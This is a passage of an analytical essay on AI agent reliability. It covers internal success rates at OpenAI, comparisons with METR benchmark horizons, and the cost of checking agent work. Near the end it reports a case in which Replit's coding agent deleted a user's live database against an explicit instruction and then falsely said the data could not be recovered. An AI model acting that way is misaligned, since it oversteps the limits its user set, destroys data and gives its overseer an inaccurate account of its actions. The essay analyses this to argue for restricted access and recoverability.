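In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI explained that it used an AI agent to classify each task's outcome and calculated success rates only from tasks whose outcome the agent could determine. If the November figures follow the same rule and a fifth of the tasks had no clear outcome, the true success rate on the shorter tasks could be from 37% to 57%. The tasks with clear outcomes may also be the most similar to benchmark tasks.

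Success rates depend heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes 60% of such tasks with occasional help would therefore finish fewer than 30% alone. According to the same report, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the intervention figure because the intern works under human direction, so the goal concerns what agents can do with help rather than how often they succeed without it.

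### Changing choices about what to delegate

The rise from 23% to 46% may overstate how much the agents improved, because the mix of tasks also changed. As researchers learn which tasks an agent does well, they give it more of them, which raises the average success rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 20% of delegated tasks are checks on training runs, with a 79% success rate, and the rest are inference coding, with a 25% success rate. The average is 36%. If the share of checks rises to 40%, the average rises to 47%, even though the agent is no better at either task.

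The bias can also run the other way. OpenAI's September report describes researchers giving agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length removes part of that effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March. To separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks, OpenAI could save a sample of the March tasks, with the code as it stood then, and run each new agent on them.

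### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The 2.2-hour horizon at OpenAI is much shorter than the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam finds a larger gap using 80% horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He takes internal figures from OpenAI's November report and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He then estimates the horizon each model would have on METR's tasks from its score on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

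Other ratios in the essay imply that the internal 80% horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is plausible because it falls between the 16 minutes from the log-logistic curve above and the 10 minutes from a Weibull curve through the same two success rates. If Naam used 12 minutes throughout, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's model is about 6.6 hours.

Naam also gives a larger ratio of 133 for OpenAI, which compares the internal figure with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most advanced models on September 1. That ratio deserves less weight because METR's November measurements put even the 50% horizon of public models at no more than 27 hours, and the 80% horizon is always much shorter.

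The ratio of 33 depends little on ECI, which may be a poor way to estimate a horizon. For earlier models, METR's 80% horizon was 0.18 to 0.25 times the 50% horizon. Multiplying a 50% horizon of 27 hours by these fractions gives an 80% horizon of 5 to 7 hours, close to Naam's estimate.

A stronger reply is that the two sides may be timing different people. METR's human times come from newcomers to a project. In a small comparison that Kwa, West and colleagues ran for METR in 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a 12-minute task could count as 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to a factor of about 2 to 7.

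Impossible tasks also lower the internal horizons. A researcher may ask for something that can't be done, perhaps because the data don't exist, while METR's test includes only tasks that somebody could complete. If 20% of the delegated tasks were impossible, the overall success rate could not exceed 80% at any task length. A curve fitted to the remaining tasks would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes instead of 16, a large change but far too little to explain the gap alone.

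The scoring also differs, because OpenAI's figure counts a task as a success only if nobody had to step in. METR's tasks come with full instructions, while a researcher may start with a one-line request and expect to clarify it later. Researchers may also save their hardest problems for agents or do the quick jobs themselves, so the tasks they delegate may not be typical of tasks of the same length.

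Finally, the figures come from two companies, and Anthropic may be ahead of both, though there is little public evidence on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, so that share doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds at unattended work.

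Naam is right that a company shouldn't plan its staffing around a benchmark horizon. But most of the gap could come from differences in what the two numbers measure, so the comparison doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. His claim that real-world progress is much slower than forecast also depends on 80% horizons, which are the hardest to estimate. The 50% horizons implied by OpenAI's figures grew almost as fast as METR's.

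### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR (2025) avoided most of these complications by scoring the same agent's work on the same tasks in two ways. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. METR had used the same tasks in an earlier experiment with professional developers. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR's staff then reviewed the work as a project's maintainers would, and found none of it ready to merge.

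The code often did the main job but lacked tests of its own, had poor documentation or broke the project's rules on style. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair a typical submission that had passed, or about a third of the time needed to do the whole task. For a developer who planned to review the code anyway, that could still be a good bargain. For an agent with permission to publish its own changes, the relevant success rate was 0 out of 18. (With so few tasks, the true rate could have been as high as 15%.)

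Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and current models would surely do better, but human review can still change the result. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, October 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run on a Google software project with nearly 17,000 automatic tests. The engineers accepted two of the agent's optimizations and rejected four. The two they accepted were valuable, with gains that included cutting the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40%. A test that scored the run by speed alone could have missed whatever made the other four unacceptable.

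Automatic tests tend to measure whether a piece of work does its main job, but users often need more. How much more depends on the work. A script that someone runs once and throws away needs no documentation, while a change to a bank's payment software has to satisfy people who will maintain it for years.

### Tasks that need judgement

Some work has no automatic test. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 report, alongside the coding and optimization tasks on which models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested. In one task without an automatic test, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical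 arguments.

Training may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning needs a signal that an attempt succeeded, which is easy to get when a program can check the answer and hard to get when the result is a research direction that may take a year to prove useful. Benchmarks need the same signal. Models have therefore improved most on the tasks that are easiest to measure, and a high score on those tasks may be a poor guide to performance on others.

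OpenAI's researchers reported something similar from daily use in interviews for the November report. They criticized agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research while people remain involved.

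Two judgement tasks are a small sample, and METR found that models are also improving on work that is hard to score. But these results concern a different problem from variation between runs, one that neither retrying nor voting would solve.

### What level of reliability does a use require?

People find agents useful despite their low success rates. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. These users check the output. Agents that work unattended need to be more reliable, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards agency.

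A small calculation shows how high that bar is. Let p be the agent's success rate, V the value of a success, C the cost of checking one result, and D the damage from a failure that nobody notices. If a check catches every failure, and a failure that someone catches is merely worthless, the average value of a run is:

with checking: pV − C

unattended: pV − (1 − p)D

Checking is worthwhile when its cost, C, is less than (1 − p)D, the average damage it prevents. Here are the results for a task worth $100 that costs $20 to check.

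| Success rate | With checking | Unattended, failure costs $10 | Unattended, failure costs $500 | Unattended, failure costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $45 | −$200 | −$24,950 |
| 90% | $70 | $89 | $40 | −$4,910 |
| 99% | $79 | $99 | $94 | −$401 |
| 99.9% | $80 | $100 | $99 | $50 |
| 99.99% | $80 | $100 | $100 | $95 |

An agent should work alone only if its success rate is above 1 − C/D, where C is the cost of checking its work and D is the damage from a failure. When a failure costs $10, checking costs more than it could save, so even an agent that fails half the time can work alone. The threshold rises to 96% when a failure costs $500 and to 99.96% when it costs $50,000, so no single threshold suits all agents. Engineers in other industries already set reliability targets this way. An international standard for industrial control systems, which Rabanser and colleagues cite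 in their submission, sets target failure rates according to how dangerous a failure would be.

By the same formulas, an agent with a 46% success rate can still be useful. If a task takes a researcher three hours, delegating it saves about 83 minutes of work on average, so it is worthwhile if writing the request and checking the result take less time than that. This ignores the cost of running the agent, which can be considerable. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent computing a day at list prices.

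Reviewers also miss some failures. Suppose a reviewer catches nine failures in ten, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and each missed failure costs $50,000. One run in a hundred then causes undetected damage, and the company loses an average of $430 per run. It needs a better agent, a better check, or a way to make failures less damaging, which is often the cheapest option.

V, C and D also change with the setting. An airline's chatbot that misstates a refund rule can make the airline liable as well as annoy a customer. In a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger. A mistake also does more harm when other work depends on it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that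 relied on it.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

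A pass-or-fail test would give that run a zero, the same as a run that put a button in the wrong place. An average success rate therefore can't show how severe an agent's failures are, so some researchers measure severity separately.

Rare failures can decide whether an agent is worth using. Suppose an agent completes 99% of its tasks, each worth $100, and an ordinary failure costs $50. It earns an average of $98.50 per run. Now suppose that one run in 10,000 also destroys a database, at a cost of $1 million. That adds an average loss of $100 per run, so the agent now loses about $1.50 per run on average, although its success rate is still 99%.

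If an agent wrongly deletes data in one of every 10,000 runs, tests are unlikely to reveal it. A benchmark with 500 runs has about a 5% chance of including such a deletion, and one deletion would lower the success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. It would take about 30,000 runs without a deletion to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. A company with a thousand customers who each use the agent ten times a day would see about one such deletion a day.

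Restricting what the agent can do is a more practical protection than trying to measure such a small probability. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, whatever its success rate. Where the work requires access, Rabanser and colleagues' submission recommends ways to undo an agent's actions, especially when no person will see them first. In the example, a backup that reduced the cost of a deletion from $1 million to $1,000 would cut the average loss from $100 per run to 10 cents, without making the agent any more reliable.
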